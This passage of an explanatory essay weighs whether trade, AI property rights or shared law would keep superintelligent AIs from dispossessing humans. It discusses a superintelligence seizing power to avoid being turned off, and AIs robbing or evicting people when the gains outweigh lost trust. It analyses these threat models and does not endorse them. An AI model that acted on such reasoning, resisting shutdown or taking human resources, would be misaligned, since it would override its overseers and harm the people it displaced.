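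Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. In an older review of research on trade between countries, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could run its economy without human workers. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how a trading partner would behave if it could replace the people it traded with.

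*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger right. An AI would own its computing resources and its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, and nobody could take them away. The paper argues that an ASI would seize power mainly because people could turn it off, so legal security would make a violent takeover inefficient. This might satisfy an AI that wanted only to survive, but not one that wanted ever more resources, as Thompson and Yudkowsky expect. People would also have given up the power to punish it by limiting its computing resources.

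The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should worry less about whether powerful machines share human values and more about whether everyone lives under the same law. AIs with different goals would need law to deal peacefully with one another. If some AIs robbed people, others might fear being robbed next. If, for example, seizing people's property would gain the AIs 100 but the resulting loss of trust among them would lose them 150, they would leave people alone, even if people produced nothing.

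This argument could protect people whom an AI would otherwise replace, because it does not depend on human work being valuable. But it requires AIs to see an attack on people's property as a threat to their own property. If AIs could clearly distinguish the two, they might lose only 5 from the loss of trust. For example, Edward I could confiscate the wealth of England's Jews without losing the Italian merchants whose money he needed.

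Shared law would be most useful to people who owned something. Horses owned nothing, but a person with a field could rent it to an AI for up to the value of the electricity that solar panels could generate there. The demand for land would then make him rich, whereas without shared law it might lead the AI to evict him. A person who had no property and could not earn enough to live on would still starve, even if everyone obeyed the law.
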